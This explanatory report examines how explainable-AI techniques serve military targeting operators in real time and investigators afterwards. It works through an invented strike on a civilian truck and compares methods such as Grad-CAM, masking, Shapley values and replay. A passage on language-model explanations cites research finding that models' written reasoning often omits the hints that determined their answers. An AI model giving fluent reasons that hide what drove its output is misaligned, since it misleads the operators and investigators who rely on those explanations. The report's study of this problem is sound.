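# Explaining AI targeting decisions: help for operators in the moment and evidence for investigators afterwards

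## Who needs an explanation of a targeting decision, and when

Armed forces use machine-learning software to detect objects in video, radar returns and satellite images, sort them into types, and recommend which to attack. Many of the models are neural networks, which store what they learn from examples as a very large set of numbers that mean nothing to a person who reads them. Explainable AI is the field of research that tries to state, in terms people can use, why a model produced a particular output. Operators need an explanation before they act on a targeting system's output, while investigators need one weeks later to find out why the action went wrong, and an explanation that suits one group can be useless to the other.

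In an invented case, a drone films a road at dusk. A target classifier, a model that assigns each detected object to a class, labels a vehicle "missile launcher" with a score of 0.91, and a red box appears around the vehicle on an operator's screen. The operator is the person who uses the system's output to approve, carry out or stop an attack. The vehicle is heading for a tunnel, so the operator has 20 seconds to decide, and approves the attack. The vehicle turns out to be a civilian truck carrying steel pipe, and the attack kills its driver.

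A strike like this comes at the end of a chain. A sensor collects images, detection software picks out the vehicle, and the classifier gives it a class. The label then goes to a decision-support system, which is software that gathers data and recommends targets or actions to the people who make the final decision. The system combines the label with other information, such as the vehicle's route or a list of protected sites, and places the vehicle among the proposed targets. A person with the authority to do so approves the attack, and a crew carries it out. *Explainable AI for Intelligence Augmentation in Multi-Domain Operations* (Preece and Cerutti, 2019) separates the low-level work of detecting, identifying and locating objects from the higher-level work of judging threat and intent. The classifier does the low-level work, and the decision-support system, which does most of the rest, relies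 on the classifier's labels. If the classifier mislabels a truck as a missile launcher, software that rightly ranks missile launchers as urgent will rank the truck as urgent too, and the ranking will look correct to anyone who inspects that step alone. This is why *Ethical Considerations for the Military Use of Artificial Intelligence in Visual Reconnaissance* (2025) calls for transparency in each layer of a decision-support system and also in the combination of layers, which it concedes is "highly challenging". Some weapons select targets themselves, so nobody approves each target, and the human decision comes earlier, when a commander sends the weapon into an area.

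Five people have questions about the truck, and some can wait far longer than others for an answer. The case and the times below are invented.

| Person | Question | Time available |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | Is this label right, and what can I check before the vehicle is gone? | 20 seconds |
| Commander | Can my crews rely on this classifier on this road at dusk, and do I switch it off tonight? | Hours |
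| Developer | What in the image produced the label, and which other trucks would get it? | Days or weeks |
| Investigator | What data came in, what did the screen show, and who did what in which order? | Weeks or months |
| Lawyer | Was it reasonable to treat the vehicle as a military target, and who answers for the mistake? | Minutes if advising before the strike, months or years after it |

The lawyer may have a prior question, about the system as a whole. Lieber Institute's *AI, the Box, and the Black* (2026), an essay that grew out of a US Cyber Command legal conference, opens its list of ten by asking whether an AI process can count as discriminating if nobody can explain its outcome. (To discriminate, in the law of war, is to tell military targets from civilians.)

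Of the five, the developer has had the most help so far. In *Meaningful XAI Based on User-Centric Design Methodology* (2023), a report for the Centre on Regulation in Europe (CERRE), Winston Maxwell and Bruno Dumas observe that explanation techniques grew out of computer scientists' need to understand their own algorithms, and that using them takes a strong background in mathematics or computing. The report separates global explanations, which cover how a system works as a whole, from local ones, which cover a single output. It lists four moments when someone may want a local explanation: during design and testing, before a person decides, while the system is acting, and afterwards, when someone wants to challenge the result. Only people who need an explanation before a decision or while the system is acting are under severe time pressure, and extra information can make an explanation worse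 for them.

### Real-time and forensic explanation

A real-time explanation is information about why a system produced an output, shown to the operator before or during the decision it bears on. A forensic explanation is an account of why both the system and its users acted as they did. Investigators build it after the event from records and tests, and they usually have to combine several sources.

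Work on self-driving cars shows how different the explanations needed in the moment and afterwards can be. Atakishiyev, Salameh and Goebel (2024), in *Safety Implications of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, discuss a test in which McAfee researchers put a black sticker on a 35 mph sign. A Tesla read the sign as 85 and accelerated. If the dashboard had displayed "The speed limit is 85 mph, accelerating", a passenger could have seen the error and intervened. That message doesn't explain why the sticker made the car read a 3 as an 8, but only an engineer needs to know that, and can start with a stored history of actions and explanations. Zhu, Shrivastava and Johnson (2023), in *Grounding Robot Navigation in Self-Defense Law*, say that an explanation given afterwards may help investigators and courts but cannot prevent the accident. In the truck case, a useful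 real-time explanation might be the words "raised launch rails" beside the red box, which would give an operator who can see that the rails are pipes a reason to stop.

*Self-Explainability in Self-Adaptive and Self-Organising Systems* (Beyer, Wisy and Tomforde, June 2026), a survey of 105 studies, nearly all about civil systems such as cars, ferries and smart homes, places a third kind of explanation between these two. It distinguishes real-time explanations, given as the system acts, from post-action explanations, which come slightly late but still in time to be useful, and forensic explanations, for failures that take long analysis to understand. Post-action explanations are easy to overlook in a military setting. An explanation two minutes after the strike is too late to help the driver, but it could help prevent a strike on a second pipe truck if one is following half a mile behind.

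Beyer and colleagues define forensic explanation more narrowly than the definition above, because they require the system to produce the explanation itself. They hold that an explanation must give the features that led to a behaviour, at least one reason for it, and the steps that followed. A heat map over an image does not qualify, because the user still has to supply the causal link. Only 24 of the 105 studies met their definition of self-explaining. On their scale from 0 to 5, no working system got past level 2, at which a system detects that its behaviour needs explaining and offers an explanation unprompted. A level 5 system can answer questions about past behaviour and hypothetical cases for every relevant audience. An investigator needs many of these level 5 abilities, so for now people will have to do most of that work themselves.

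### Six roles and three layers

The five people in the table are specific to one strike. Tomsett, Braines and colleagues (2018), in *Interpretable to Whom?*, offer a more general scheme, developed with funding from the US Army Research Laboratory and the UK Ministry of Defence. They name six roles that a person can have in relation to a machine-learning system:

- Creators build or own it.
- Operators give it inputs and receive its outputs.
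- Executors make decisions that its outputs inform.
- Decision-subjects are the people those decisions affect.
- Data-subjects are the people whose personal data went into its training.
- Examiners audit or investigate it.

One of their worked scenarios is a mission to kill or capture someone. Military analysts are the operators, the mission commander is the executor, and the members of a later tribunal are the examiners. Their "operator" therefore differs somewhat from the operator in the truck case, who both runs the software and decides. One person may hold several roles, and a 20-second deadline makes that likely.

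The decision-subject in this scenario is "the target, or agent identified as the target". Tomsett and colleagues suppose that this person wants to know how to avoid detection, which an army has an obvious reason to withhold. This fits an enemy crew much better than the truck driver, who didn't know that any system was tracking him and whose family will want to know afterwards why he was targeted. Zhu and colleagues point out that explanations of a robot's actions given after the event tend to leave out passers-by, who have no access to the robot later. Access is even harder to get for a family on the other side of a front line.

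The scheme is most exact about examiners. An investigator needs the system either to have stored its decisions with their explanations or to be able to regenerate the same explanations it gave at the time. Investigators may also want to replay a decision by running the preserved model on the preserved inputs, unchanged or altered, to test what caused the output. They could check, for example, whether the label would have changed at noon or if the pipes had been under a tarpaulin. The test is valid only if the model responds as it would have on the day. Tomsett and colleagues warn that ensuring this could take a lot of resources for models that keep updating themselves in use.

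*Beyond Expertise and Roles* (2021) criticises schemes of this sort for treating roles as fairly static and confusing what people know with what they need, since an auditor with little machine-learning expertise may still want the fine detail usually reserved for developers. Interviews by Hoffman and colleagues, summarised in *A Scoresheet for Explainable AI* (Winikoff, Thangarajah and Rodriguez, 2025), found that people took up the viewpoints of different roles at different times. The objection matters for targeting decisions because the operator who needed three words on a screen at dusk may need a complete record of that screen a month later to defend the decision.

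The scheme also covers what an explanation contains. *Stakeholders in Explainable AI* (Preece, Harborne and colleagues, 2018) proposes a single package with three layers, from which each recipient takes what they need. Traceability, the bottom layer, ties the explanation to the model's internal states, for instance through a saliency map, an image overlay marking the regions that, by some calculation, most affected the output. Justification links those regions to meaningful features, for instance by identifying a bright patch as a set of launch rails. Assurance gives grounds for confidence in the system more generally, such as examples showing that it does not label pipe trucks as launchers.

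Preece and colleagues assign traceability mainly to developers and theorists, justification to developers and users, and assurance to users and "ethicists", their term for people concerned with fairness and accountability. In terms of the six roles, traceability suits creators. Justification suits creators, operators and executors. Assurance suits operators and executors, as well as examiners, decision-subjects and data-subjects, whose concerns are closest to the ethicists'.

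Leaving examiners out of the bottom layer looks like a mistake. Tomsett and colleagues, a group with largely the same members, say that examiners need information about a system's internal workings as well as explanations of its outputs. An investigator with only the justification layer has a plausible account but nothing to check it against. The important property is faithfulness, or how well an explanation matches the process that produced the output. Winikoff and colleagues note that an invented explanation can be worse than none.

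An operator can't read through counterexamples in 20 seconds, so the top layer, assurance, has to come from training, long before the red box appears. Justification is then the only layer with much chance of fitting on the screen. Preece and Cerutti give an example of why showing only the bottom layer, traceability, would be dangerous. A crowd in a marketplace is performing a harmless local dance. Cameras pick up sudden "violent" movement, and microphones then pick up rhythmic chanting. Traceability would highlight the violent motions, and an analyst who saw nothing else would probably grow more confident in the wrong reading.

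"Traceability" also has a wider sense in military writing, where it means the ability to follow a decision back through records of data, software versions, displays and human actions. A system that is traceable in the narrow sense may still lack these records. For example, a saliency map attached to the truck's label is little help if nobody logged which version of the classifier was running.

### Learning, fault and permission to field

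Three activities are called reviews, and each needs explanations for a different purpose. An after-action review is a structured discussion after an operation or exercise, held to learn from it rather than to assign blame. An investigation is a formal inquiry into an incident and may lead to findings of fault, discipline or prosecution. A weapons review is the check a state makes before fielding a weapon to see whether its use would break international law.

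An after-action review and a disciplinary investigation may go over the same recordings, even in the same week. Winikoff and colleagues cite the difference between a novice who asks why something odd happened in order to learn and an expert who investigates to assign blame. In an after-action review, the operator who approved the strike on the truck can admit to having relied on the colour of the box alone, and the unit can change its drill the next morning. If the admission may end up in a disciplinary file, the operator has a strong reason to keep quiet. A military that holds only after-action reviews may learn a good deal while nobody is held accountable for the driver's death.

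A weapons review takes place before the classifier labels this truck, so it needs global explanations of how the classifier works, which vehicles were in its training and test data, and where it fails. An investigation needs a local explanation of why the truck got its label that evening, although investigators may also return to the earlier review, for instance to ask whether anyone had tested the classifier on pipe trucks. *'Explicability' as a way to secure accountability*, by Article 36, a campaign group that shares its name with the treaty article on weapons reviews, calls for a single legal requirement to serve both reviews and investigations. The requirement would give national reviews a basis for scrutinising new technology, make legal judgements about use easier, and prohibit some kinds of system.

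A single requirement, such as transparency, may call for several kinds of evidence. *IEEE P7001* (Winfield, Booth and colleagues, 2021) describes a draft engineering standard that scores transparency from 0 to 5 separately for users, the public, safety certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers and expert witnesses. A system can therefore score well for users and badly for investigators. Certifiers need proof of how the maker tested the system. Investigators need a record of the events before the accident and, ideally, details of the system's internal decision process, so the drafters consider something like an aircraft's flight recorder essential. Lawyers need to be able to interpret what the investigators found.

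For any real incident, there are three things to establish: what the system showed the person who was deciding, what anyone could reconstruct afterwards, and what consequences followed and for whom. In the truck case, the system showed a red box, a label and a number, with no reason given. What anyone could reconstruct depends on whether the video, the classifier version, the display and the operator's actions survived, and whether investigators could get access to them. Accountability is the duty of a person, organisation or state to answer for an outcome and bear consequences for it. A complete reconstruction does not bring it about, because the commander, the manufacturer and the state could all carry on as before even if investigators traced the label to individual pixels and published all their findings.

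## What explanation techniques compute, how long they take and who can use them

Most explanation techniques either trace a model's calculation backwards, which requires access to the model's internals, or run the model again on altered inputs, which takes time. Applied to the pipe truck, the fastest techniques finish in well under a second and the slowest take minutes.

The times calculated below assume that one run of the classifier takes 20 milliseconds, which is realistic for a computer small enough to fly. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) measured about 20 milliseconds per run for a traffic-sign classifier on a Jetson Orin Nano, a small Nvidia computer for robots and vehicles. *Embedded Bi-Temporal Building Damage Assessment for On-Board Data Reduction* (2026) measured 25.6 to 38.8 milliseconds for software that finds damaged buildings, running on a larger computer from the same line.

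### Confidence scores and warnings of unfamiliar input

The 0.91 beside the truck takes no extra time, because the classifier computes it in choosing a label. A typical classifier gives each class $c$ that it knows a raw score $z_c$, then converts the raw scores into positive numbers that add up to 1:

$$p_c = \frac{e^{z_c}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Suppose the classes are missile launcher, truck and bus, with raw scores of 4, 1.5 and 0. The formula gives 0.91, 0.07 and 0.02. Raw scores of −6, −8.5 and −10 give the same result, so an operator can't tell from the 0.91 whether the vehicle looks a lot like a launcher or only more like a launcher than like a truck or bus. The 0.91 also doesn't mean a 91% chance of being right, unless someone has checked that about 91 in 100 labels with that score are correct, preferably on images taken at dusk on similar roads.

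A warning of unfamiliar input is meant to catch vehicles that fit none of the classes. The software compares the raw scores, or other numbers inside the model, with their usual range on the training images, and warns the operator if they fall outside it. Small computers can run such checks. *Disentangled and Distilled Encoder for Out-of-Distribution Reasoning with Rademacher Guarantees* (2025) describes timing tests with 1,000 images on a Jetson Nano. An operator can read "Unlike the training images" within 20 seconds, and it gives them a reason to wait. But a load of pipes may produce internal numbers so close to a launcher's that no warning appears.

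### Heat maps from gradients

A saliency map shows which parts of the image affect the score. *Explainable Deep Learning* (Ras, Xie and colleagues, 2020) divides the methods for making one into gradient methods, which calculate how sensitive the output is to each part of the image, and perturbation methods, which change the image and compare the outputs.

Grad-CAM is a widely used gradient method. It works on feature maps, which are coarse grids inside the network. Each feature map $A^k$ records where one learned pattern turned up, such as a row of wheels or a set of slanting bars. With $y^c$ as the raw score for class $c$, here "missile launcher", Grad-CAM computes

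$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_i\sum_j \frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}, \qquad L^c = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k\Big)$$

The derivative measures how much the launcher score would rise if cell $(i,j)$ of map $k$ rose slightly. The map's weight is the average of this derivative over all $Z$ cells. The software then adds up the weighted maps, sets negative totals to zero (the ReLU step), and stretches the resulting heatmap over the photograph. For the truck, the heatmap might colour the load bed red.

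Grad-CAM takes one ordinary run and one backward pass. If the backward pass takes twice as long as the run, the total is about 60 milliseconds. Xiang, Li and Dai (*EIVE*, 2026) measured 0.16 to 0.22 seconds per object for Grad-CAM on everyday photographs, using a desktop graphics card, and 0.44 to 0.53 seconds on larger street images. A frame with a dozen vehicles would take two seconds or more. Their method, EIVE, builds its map from numbers that one family of detectors computes anyway, and takes 0.04 to 0.08 seconds per object on the everyday photographs.

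A saliency map that highlights the load bed of a truck carrying pipes doesn't show why that area affected the classifier's score. The classifier may respond to launch rails, which the pipes resemble, or to any long straight objects on a flatbed. *Defining Explainable AI for Requirements Analysis* (Sheh and Monteath, 2026) separates explanations that identify the attributes a model used from explanations of how it used them, and puts saliency maps in the first group. Operators may also interpret the same highlighted area differently.

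A heat map can also be unfaithful to the model. Xiang and colleagues tested this by deleting the pixels that each map ranked highest, a few at a time, and tracking the detector's confidence. If a map is faithful, confidence should fall early. On a detector called DETR, Grad-CAM scored 0.97, where lower is better and a score near 1 means that confidence hardly changed as the pixels were deleted. D-RISE, a much slower method based on random masking, scored 0.77, and EIVE scored 0.73. Grad-CAM also did worse than D-RISE on the other four detectors. The main results cover only objects that the detectors had labelled correctly, so they would have excluded the pipe truck. They therefore provide little evidence of how faithful the maps are for the mistakes that investigators study.

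### Covering parts of the image

Someone without access to the model's internals can use occlusion, in which the software moves a blank patch across the image, reruns the model at each position and records how far the score drops. An image 224 pixels square divides into 196 patches of 16 by 16 pixels, so at 20 milliseconds a run, occlusion takes 3.9 seconds. The operator then has 16 seconds left to read the resulting map, look at the vehicle and decide. If the drone has only one processor, it also can't classify new video frames during those 3.9 seconds. *On the Effectiveness of Methods and Metrics for Explainable AI* (2025) measured an average of 2.04 seconds for occlusion and less than a second for Grad-CAM on satellite and aerial images.

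Random masking covers many places at once. *A Comparison of Deep Saliency Map Generators on Multispectral Data* (2021) gives the formula for RISE, the original version for classifiers:

$$S^c = \frac{1}{\mathbb{E}[M]\,N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} p_i^c\, M_i$$

Here $M_i$ is one of $N$ random masks and $p_i^c$ is the score for class $c$ when only the unmasked parts of the image are visible. A pixel is bright on the map if the score tends to be high when that pixel is visible.

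Petsiuk, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Black-box Explanation of Object Detectors via Saliency Maps*, adapted this method to detectors, which draw boxes around objects as well as label them. Their version, D-RISE, finds the detection in each masked image that best matches the original one. It scores a match by multiplying together the overlap between the two boxes, the similarity of their class scores and, where the detector supplies it, a score for whether the box contains any object.

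With 5,000 masks at 20 milliseconds each, the truck's map takes 100 seconds. By then, the truck has been in the tunnel for over a minute. Petsiuk and colleagues measured about 70 seconds for one detector and 170 for another on a data-centre graphics card, although a single set of runs served every object in the image. Xiang and colleagues used 2,000 masks and needed 18 to 56 seconds per object on everyday photographs. Running altered inputs in batches is faster. *Post-Hoc Uncertainty-Aware Explanations for Deployed Power Quality Disturbance Classifiers via Laplace Approximation* (2026), a paper on faults in electricity supply, reports that batching substantially cuts processing time on a graphics processor. How much a drone would gain depends on its spare memory and power.

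*Real-Time Incremental Explanations for Object Detectors in Autonomous Driving* (Calderón-Peña, Chockler and Kelly, 2024) presents a faster method for video, which computes one map with D-RISE, then shifts and rescales it as the object moves through later frames. With one detector and one set of driving videos, this cut the time from 45 seconds to 1.2 seconds. Across all twelve pairings of detector and dataset, the method was between 6 and 160 times faster. It assumes that the object is rigid and does not rotate, which is reasonable for a car seen from the car behind, but the truck appears to turn when seen from a circling drone. The first map also takes the full time, so the method would help the operator only if the system had started computing the truck's map well before the 20 seconds began.

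This delay doesn't matter to an investigator. D-RISE needs only the detector's inputs and outputs, so it works even if the model's maker won't reveal the internals. It can also explain a box and label that the detector never produced, so investigators could find which parts of the image supported "civilian truck". Petsiuk and colleagues found that detectors often rely on things outside the box, such as a tap when labelling a sink. Masking might show that the launcher score depended on the tunnel entrance, which investigators couldn't discover by looking at the vehicle alone.

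### Sharing the score among regions

Covering one patch at a time can give the wrong answer when two parts of an image provide similar evidence. Suppose the pipes and the long shadow they cast at dusk each suggest a launcher. In this invented example, the score is 0.91 with both visible, 0.85 with only one visible and 0.05 with neither. Covering either one lowers the score by only 0.06, so occlusion would suggest that neither matters much.

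Shapley values, which come from cooperative game theory, avoid this. The software reveals the regions in every possible order, records how much each region adds when it appears, and averages the results. The pipes add 0.80 if they appear first and 0.06 if they appear second, so their Shapley value is 0.43. The shadow has the same value, and the two add up to the whole rise from 0.05 to 0.91.

The number of combinations doubles with every extra region. Ten regions need 1,024 runs, which take 20.5 seconds, slightly longer than the operator's deadline allows. The 196 patches would need about $10^{59}$ runs, so practical methods such as KernelSHAP try only a sample of the combinations. *FastSHAP* (2021) reports that KernelSHAP still took 1,089.5 minutes to explain 1,000 images, or 65 seconds each, against 0.02 seconds for Grad-CAM. The FastSHAP method trains a second network to predict the Shapley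 values. Training took about two and a half hours for this set of images, after which each explanation took about 2 milliseconds. Calderón-Peña and colleagues object that the second network would need explaining too.

Sampling also makes results vary. LIME, a related method, fits a simple formula to the model's outputs on many altered copies of an image. In *Interpretable breast cancer classification using CNNs on mammographic images* (2024), LIME averaged 50.5 seconds per image, and five runs on the same image gave substantially different maps. SHAP, which estimates Shapley values, varied less. An investigator who runs LIME once could conclude that the model responded to the pipes, and an expert for the manufacturer could run it again and conclude that the model responded to the shadow.

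### Tracing the label back to training images

Heat maps and Shapley values don't show how the classifier came to associate pipes with launchers. Sheh and Monteath give a military example in which an image recogniser mistakes a turtle for a weapon. The people in charge would want to know which features of the turtle caused the label and how training produced the error, since the training explanation could show where it will happen again.

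The simplest approach is to look up the nearest training examples. The classifier turns every image into a list of numbers before it assigns a class, and the software finds the training images whose numbers are closest to the truck's. If the developer has stored the lists in advance, the search can take a fraction of a second. It might return six launchers photographed at dusk and no pipe trucks, or a pipe truck that someone had mislabelled as a launcher. A developer can start looking for the cause of the error in those images, although their similarity to the truck doesn't prove that they caused it. An operator could perhaps compare one of them with the vehicle on the screen.

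Influence functions get closer to cause. They estimate how the model's error on the truck would change if a training image $z$ had counted slightly more in training:

$$I(z,x) = -\nabla_\theta L(x)^{\top} H^{-1}\, \nabla_\theta L(z)$$

$L$ is the loss, the measure of error that training tries to reduce, and $\theta$ is the model's weights, the numbers it learned. The two gradients measure how changes in the weights would affect the error on the truck $x$ and on the training image. $H$ is a table of second derivatives with a row and a column for every weight. For a network with 25 million weights, the table would have 625 trillion entries, so software has to approximate it.

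*Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment* (Bhatt, Xiang and colleagues, 2019) describes an organisation that tried influence functions on insurance-risk models, hoping to show customers which past drivers had most affected their premium. The calculation took too long to be practical, and many of the drivers it identified were outliers who influenced the prediction for everybody. An investigation of the truck could similarly find one badly exposed photograph that affects every vehicle's label. Both techniques need the training data as well as the model, and the manufacturer may hold the data.

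### Counterfactual replay

A counterfactual explanation gives a change to the input that would have changed the output. Bhatt and colleagues state the usual version as finding the input $c$ that is closest to the original $x$ but gets a different result:

$$\min_c\ d(x,c) \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x) \neq f(c)$$

The smallest change to an image that would alter a classifier's output may be a set of pixel adjustments too small to see, which no physical change to a truck could cause. Bhatt and colleagues point out that attackers use the same formula to fool classifiers. Investigators therefore need to restrict the search to changes that could happen on a real road, such as a truck carrying a different load. *On Thin Ice* (2025) describes a related test, which searched for the smallest edit to an aerial photograph that made a detector miss an animal.

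Running the preserved model on a hundred edited images takes two seconds. Making a hundred realistic images of the truck could take days, and investigators also need everything that determined the original output:

- **Original sensor data.** Investigators need the frames exactly as the classifier received them, with their times. The system in *Beyond Benchmarks* classifies only some of the video frames and carries the labels forward to the rest. In a system like that, the frame on the operator's screen at the moment of approval may be one that the classifier never processed.
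- **Preprocessing.** The code that cropped, resized and brightened each frame can change a label by itself.
- **Model weights.** These must come from the version that was running that evening.
- **Software versions.** Different libraries, drivers and chips can round numbers differently.
- **Settings.** These include the score needed to draw a box and the precision of the arithmetic. The building-damage software used 16-bit numbers on one chip and 8-bit numbers on another.
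- **Random seeds.** A seed is the starting number for any step that involves chance. Repeating a LIME map or a language model's answer requires the same seed.

Investigators should first rerun the system on the recorded data of the truck with nothing changed. If it again returns "missile launcher" at 0.91, they can start making changes. A score of 0.62 would mean that something in the setup differs from that evening, and until they find it they can't tell what a further change in the score means.

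An update can destroy this evidence. If engineers replace the model, the new version may label the truck correctly, but that does not show why the old version failed. If the old weights no longer exist, investigators have only the scores and explanations the system logged at the time.

Radio links have limited capacity, so a drone may classify the full frame on board and send back a compressed copy. The building-damage software can compress its internal image data by a factor of 64 to reduce transmission. Video compression discards fine detail, including edges that might make a pipe look like a rail. If investigators rerun the classifier on the copy and get the label "truck", they can't tell whether compression removed the detail that caused the original label or their setup was wrong in some other way.

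If the system kept none of the input, investigators can film similar trucks at dusk and count how often the preserved model mislabels them. The count would be good evidence of whether the classifier was fit for use on that road, but it would not establish what caused the label on the evening of the strike.

Sheh and Monteath set a stricter standard for forensic work. They want explanations that come from the process that made the decision and keep its meaning, and they advise extreme caution with AI that can't supply them. A full printout of a neural network's weights and internal values is accurate, as they acknowledge, but nobody can read it. For a neural network, replay is probably the best compromise, because it tests the real model and gives results that a person can follow. But it covers only the model, so it can't show whether the operator would have held fire if the screen had said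 "truck".

### Reasons written by a language model

Of all the techniques, having a language model write the explanation produces the most readable result. A decision-support system could use the model to put a sentence beside the red box, such as "Raised launch rails; route matches known launch sites." If the model writes 30 words a second, a 60-word explanation takes two seconds to write, although reading it takes far longer.

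A language model generates text one piece at a time, choosing each piece as a likely continuation of what came before. If it receives only the label and the route, it has no information about why the classifier chose "missile launcher", and it will probably give the reasons that usually go with a launcher. Sheh and Monteath call this post-hoc rationalisation and note that a user may be unable to tell it from an account of the real process.

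The problem remains when the same model makes the decision and writes the reasons. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic added hints to multiple-choice questions and examined cases where a hint changed a model's answer. The written reasoning mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek R1. The figures may differ for newer models, but the experiment shows that fluent reasons can omit what determined the answer. In a targeting system, the omitted factor might be an analyst's earlier note calling the vehicle hostile.

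Investigators should still keep the text because it is evidence of what the operator read. They can also test it by replay. For example, if the system cited launch rails, they can edit out the pipes and see whether the recommendation changes.

### Who has used these techniques

For their 2019 paper, Bhatt and colleagues interviewed about 50 people at about 30 organisations. About 20 were data scientists who did not yet use explanation tools. The other 30 or so, from about 20 organisations, described how their organisations used explanations. Machine-learning engineers were the most common users, and they mainly used explanations to check and debug their own models. The paper lists eight deployments, all civil. Five served engineers, and the other three served loan officers, insurance risk analysts and content moderators.

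The interviews help explain why so few explanations reached anyone else. Influential training examples took too long to compute, plausible counterfactuals were hard to find, and explanations often contradicted what experts in the field believed. Engineers found individual heat maps useful. At a company that detected drivers' facial expressions, they showed that a detector for raised cheeks was responding to the mouth, because people raise their cheeks when they smile. But the company could not find a way to combine heat maps from 100 million frames.

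More recent studies suggest a wider intended audience but many of the same difficulties. *Position* (Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 34 people who had used explanation methods on models that weren't interpretable by design. About 62% had meant their explanations for machine-learning researchers and practitioners, 50% for experts in other fields and 29% for non-experts (respondents could choose several). The survey can't show that explanations now reach more users than they did in 2019, because it asked about intended audiences and about 70% of respondents worked in universities. About three-quarters had found the methods moderately or significantly helpful, but 44% said they did not know how to check an explanation's quality, and nearly a quarter had not checked whether theirs were correct.

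For *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing*, Dhaini, Müller and colleagues (2025) interviewed 15 specialists in language software from industry and universities, 11 of whom considered their explanation methods insufficient. Explanations were slow to generate, which made real-time use difficult, and the specialists' usual methods were infeasible on large language models. *Seeing through the Eyes of AI* (2026), which is about explanations in augmented reality, likewise finds that people mostly use after-the-fact methods for offline analysis at a desktop computer.

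Published running times also tend to come from desktop and data-centre computers. *Human-Centered Explainable AI for TinyML Edge Devices* (2026) compares heat-map methods meant for a small microcontroller, but does not time them directly on that chip. A military that wants heat maps on a drone will have to measure how long they take on the drone's own computer.

The techniques fast enough for operators are mostly those that reveal the least about what caused an output, and being fast enough doesn't mean they improve operators' decisions. In the table, times marked "assumed" are based on 20 milliseconds per run or, for the language model, on the writing speed given above. Times marked "published" come from desktop or data-centre hardware.

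| Technique | Time | Access needed | Operator | Investigator | Developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence score | No extra time | Outputs | Instant, easy to over-trust | Useful if logged | Useful for checking scores against real accuracy |
| Warning of unfamiliar input | Little extra time (estimate) | Raw scores or internals, and their usual range | A clear reason to wait | Shows whether the system flagged a problem | Finds gaps in training data |
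| Grad-CAM | 0.06 s assumed; 0.16–0.53 s per object published | Weights and internals | Fast, but shows only where | A lead to test | Good for spotting wrong cues |
| Occlusion, 196 patches | 4 s assumed; 2 s published | Inputs and outputs | Borderline | Good, but can miss joint causes | Good |
| Random masking, 5,000 masks | 100 s assumed; 70–170 s published | Inputs and outputs | Too slow | Good, even for a closed model | Good |
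| Shapley values | 20 s for ten regions assumed; 65 s published for a sampled version | Inputs and outputs | Too slow without a second, trained network | Good if the seed is on record | Good |
| Nearest training examples | Under 1 s with a prepared index (estimate) | Internals and training images | One picture might help | A strong lead | Very useful |
| Influence functions | Minutes or longer (estimate) | Weights and training data | Too slow | A lead, often to outliers | Useful for finding bad data |
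| Counterfactual replay | 0.02 s per run assumed; days to prepare | Everything on the replay list | No use in the moment | Best test of what caused the label | Best test of a proposed fix |
| Language model's reasons | 2 s for 60 words assumed | The model's text output | Easy to read, possibly false | Evidence of what the operator read | Weak evidence of cause |

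## Whether explanations help operators who have seconds to decide

Software can put a score, a heat map or a sentence of reasons beside the red box before the pipe truck reaches the tunnel. An operator who sees one may notice that the label is wrong or become more confident in it. Psychologists call the tendency to rely too much on automated advice automation bias. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) describe two forms of it in *What is Human in Judgment?*. In errors of omission, people fail to act because the machine raised no alert, and in errors of commission, they act on bad advice. The strike on the truck was an error of commission. People can also make the opposite mistake, algorithm aversion, and reject automated advice even when they have evidence that it is more reliable than the alternatives. To be useful in real time, an explanation has to lead operators to reject more of the wrong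 recommendations, without rejecting many of the right ones, before time runs out.

### The case for real-time explanation

DARPA, the US defence research agency, set out to build AI systems that could explain their decisions to the people who rely on them. In *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, a briefing for research teams that might bid for the work, Gunning (2016) listed the questions these users have: why the system did one thing and not another, when it succeeds and when it fails, when they can trust it, and how they can correct an error. The programme's stated aim was for users to "understand, appropriately trust, and effectively manage" AI systems. The word "appropriately" matters because it includes trusting a system less when it deserves less trust.

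DARPA's four-year programme on explainable AI began in May 2017, with 11 teams building explainable systems and another studying the psychology of explanation. Gunning and Aha (2019), in *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*, insist that only experiments with people can show whether an explanation works. The evaluators planned to compare users who received full, partial or no explanations, as well as users of an ordinary system that could not explain itself. They would assess whether users liked the explanations, could predict what the system would do, performed their task better, and trusted the system to the right degree.

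The programme had two test problems. In one, an analyst searches large amounts of video and other data and decides which of the items flagged by the system to pursue. In the other, an operator directs autonomous vehicles through simulated missions. The system explains its behaviour in an after-action review, and the operator then decides which tasks to delegate next time. Neither description mentions a deadline of seconds, so the programme promised less to the truck's operator than its general aims suggest.

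*Explainable AI (XAI)*, a set of DARPA slides by Turek from 2021, summarises user studies with 12,700 participants, about 10,800 of whom took part unsupervised. Users preferred systems that gave explanations. Explanations improved performance only on tasks hard enough for people to need them, and they were more helpful when the AI was wrong, especially in unusual cases. That last finding is the programme's best support for real-time explanation, because operators face the same problem when the AI mislabels an unusual vehicle. But the slides also report that the mental effort of interpreting an explanation can make performance worse. They give no effect sizes or time limits, so they don't show whether an explanation would help or hinder an operator with 20 seconds to decide.

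Lawyers saw a use for the programme early on. Salmanowitz (2018), in *Explainable AI and the Legality of Autonomous Weapon Systems*, argued that a person supervising a weapon that picks its own targets could catch early missteps in its analysis if the weapon gave its reasons at each stage. Salmanowitz also suggested programming the weapon to attack only if its explanation met certain criteria. This check would run at machine speed, but civilians' safety would depend on whether the explanation matched the weapon's actual reasoning, and nobody would read it.

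Scott Sullivan, a law professor at the US Military Academy at West Point, makes a fuller legal argument in the Lieber Institute's *Targeting in the Black Box* (2024). The law of war requires commanders to distinguish military targets from civilians by honestly judging the available facts. Sullivan argues that a commander can hardly do this when only the system has the facts. Commanders must also weigh expected civilian harm against military advantage, and they can't tell whether a system has done this sensibly without seeing how it did so. They must also take precautions, which include verifying the target and taking constant care to spare civilians. To verify a recommendation, Sullivan says, a commander needs to know what information led to it and how the system weighed it.

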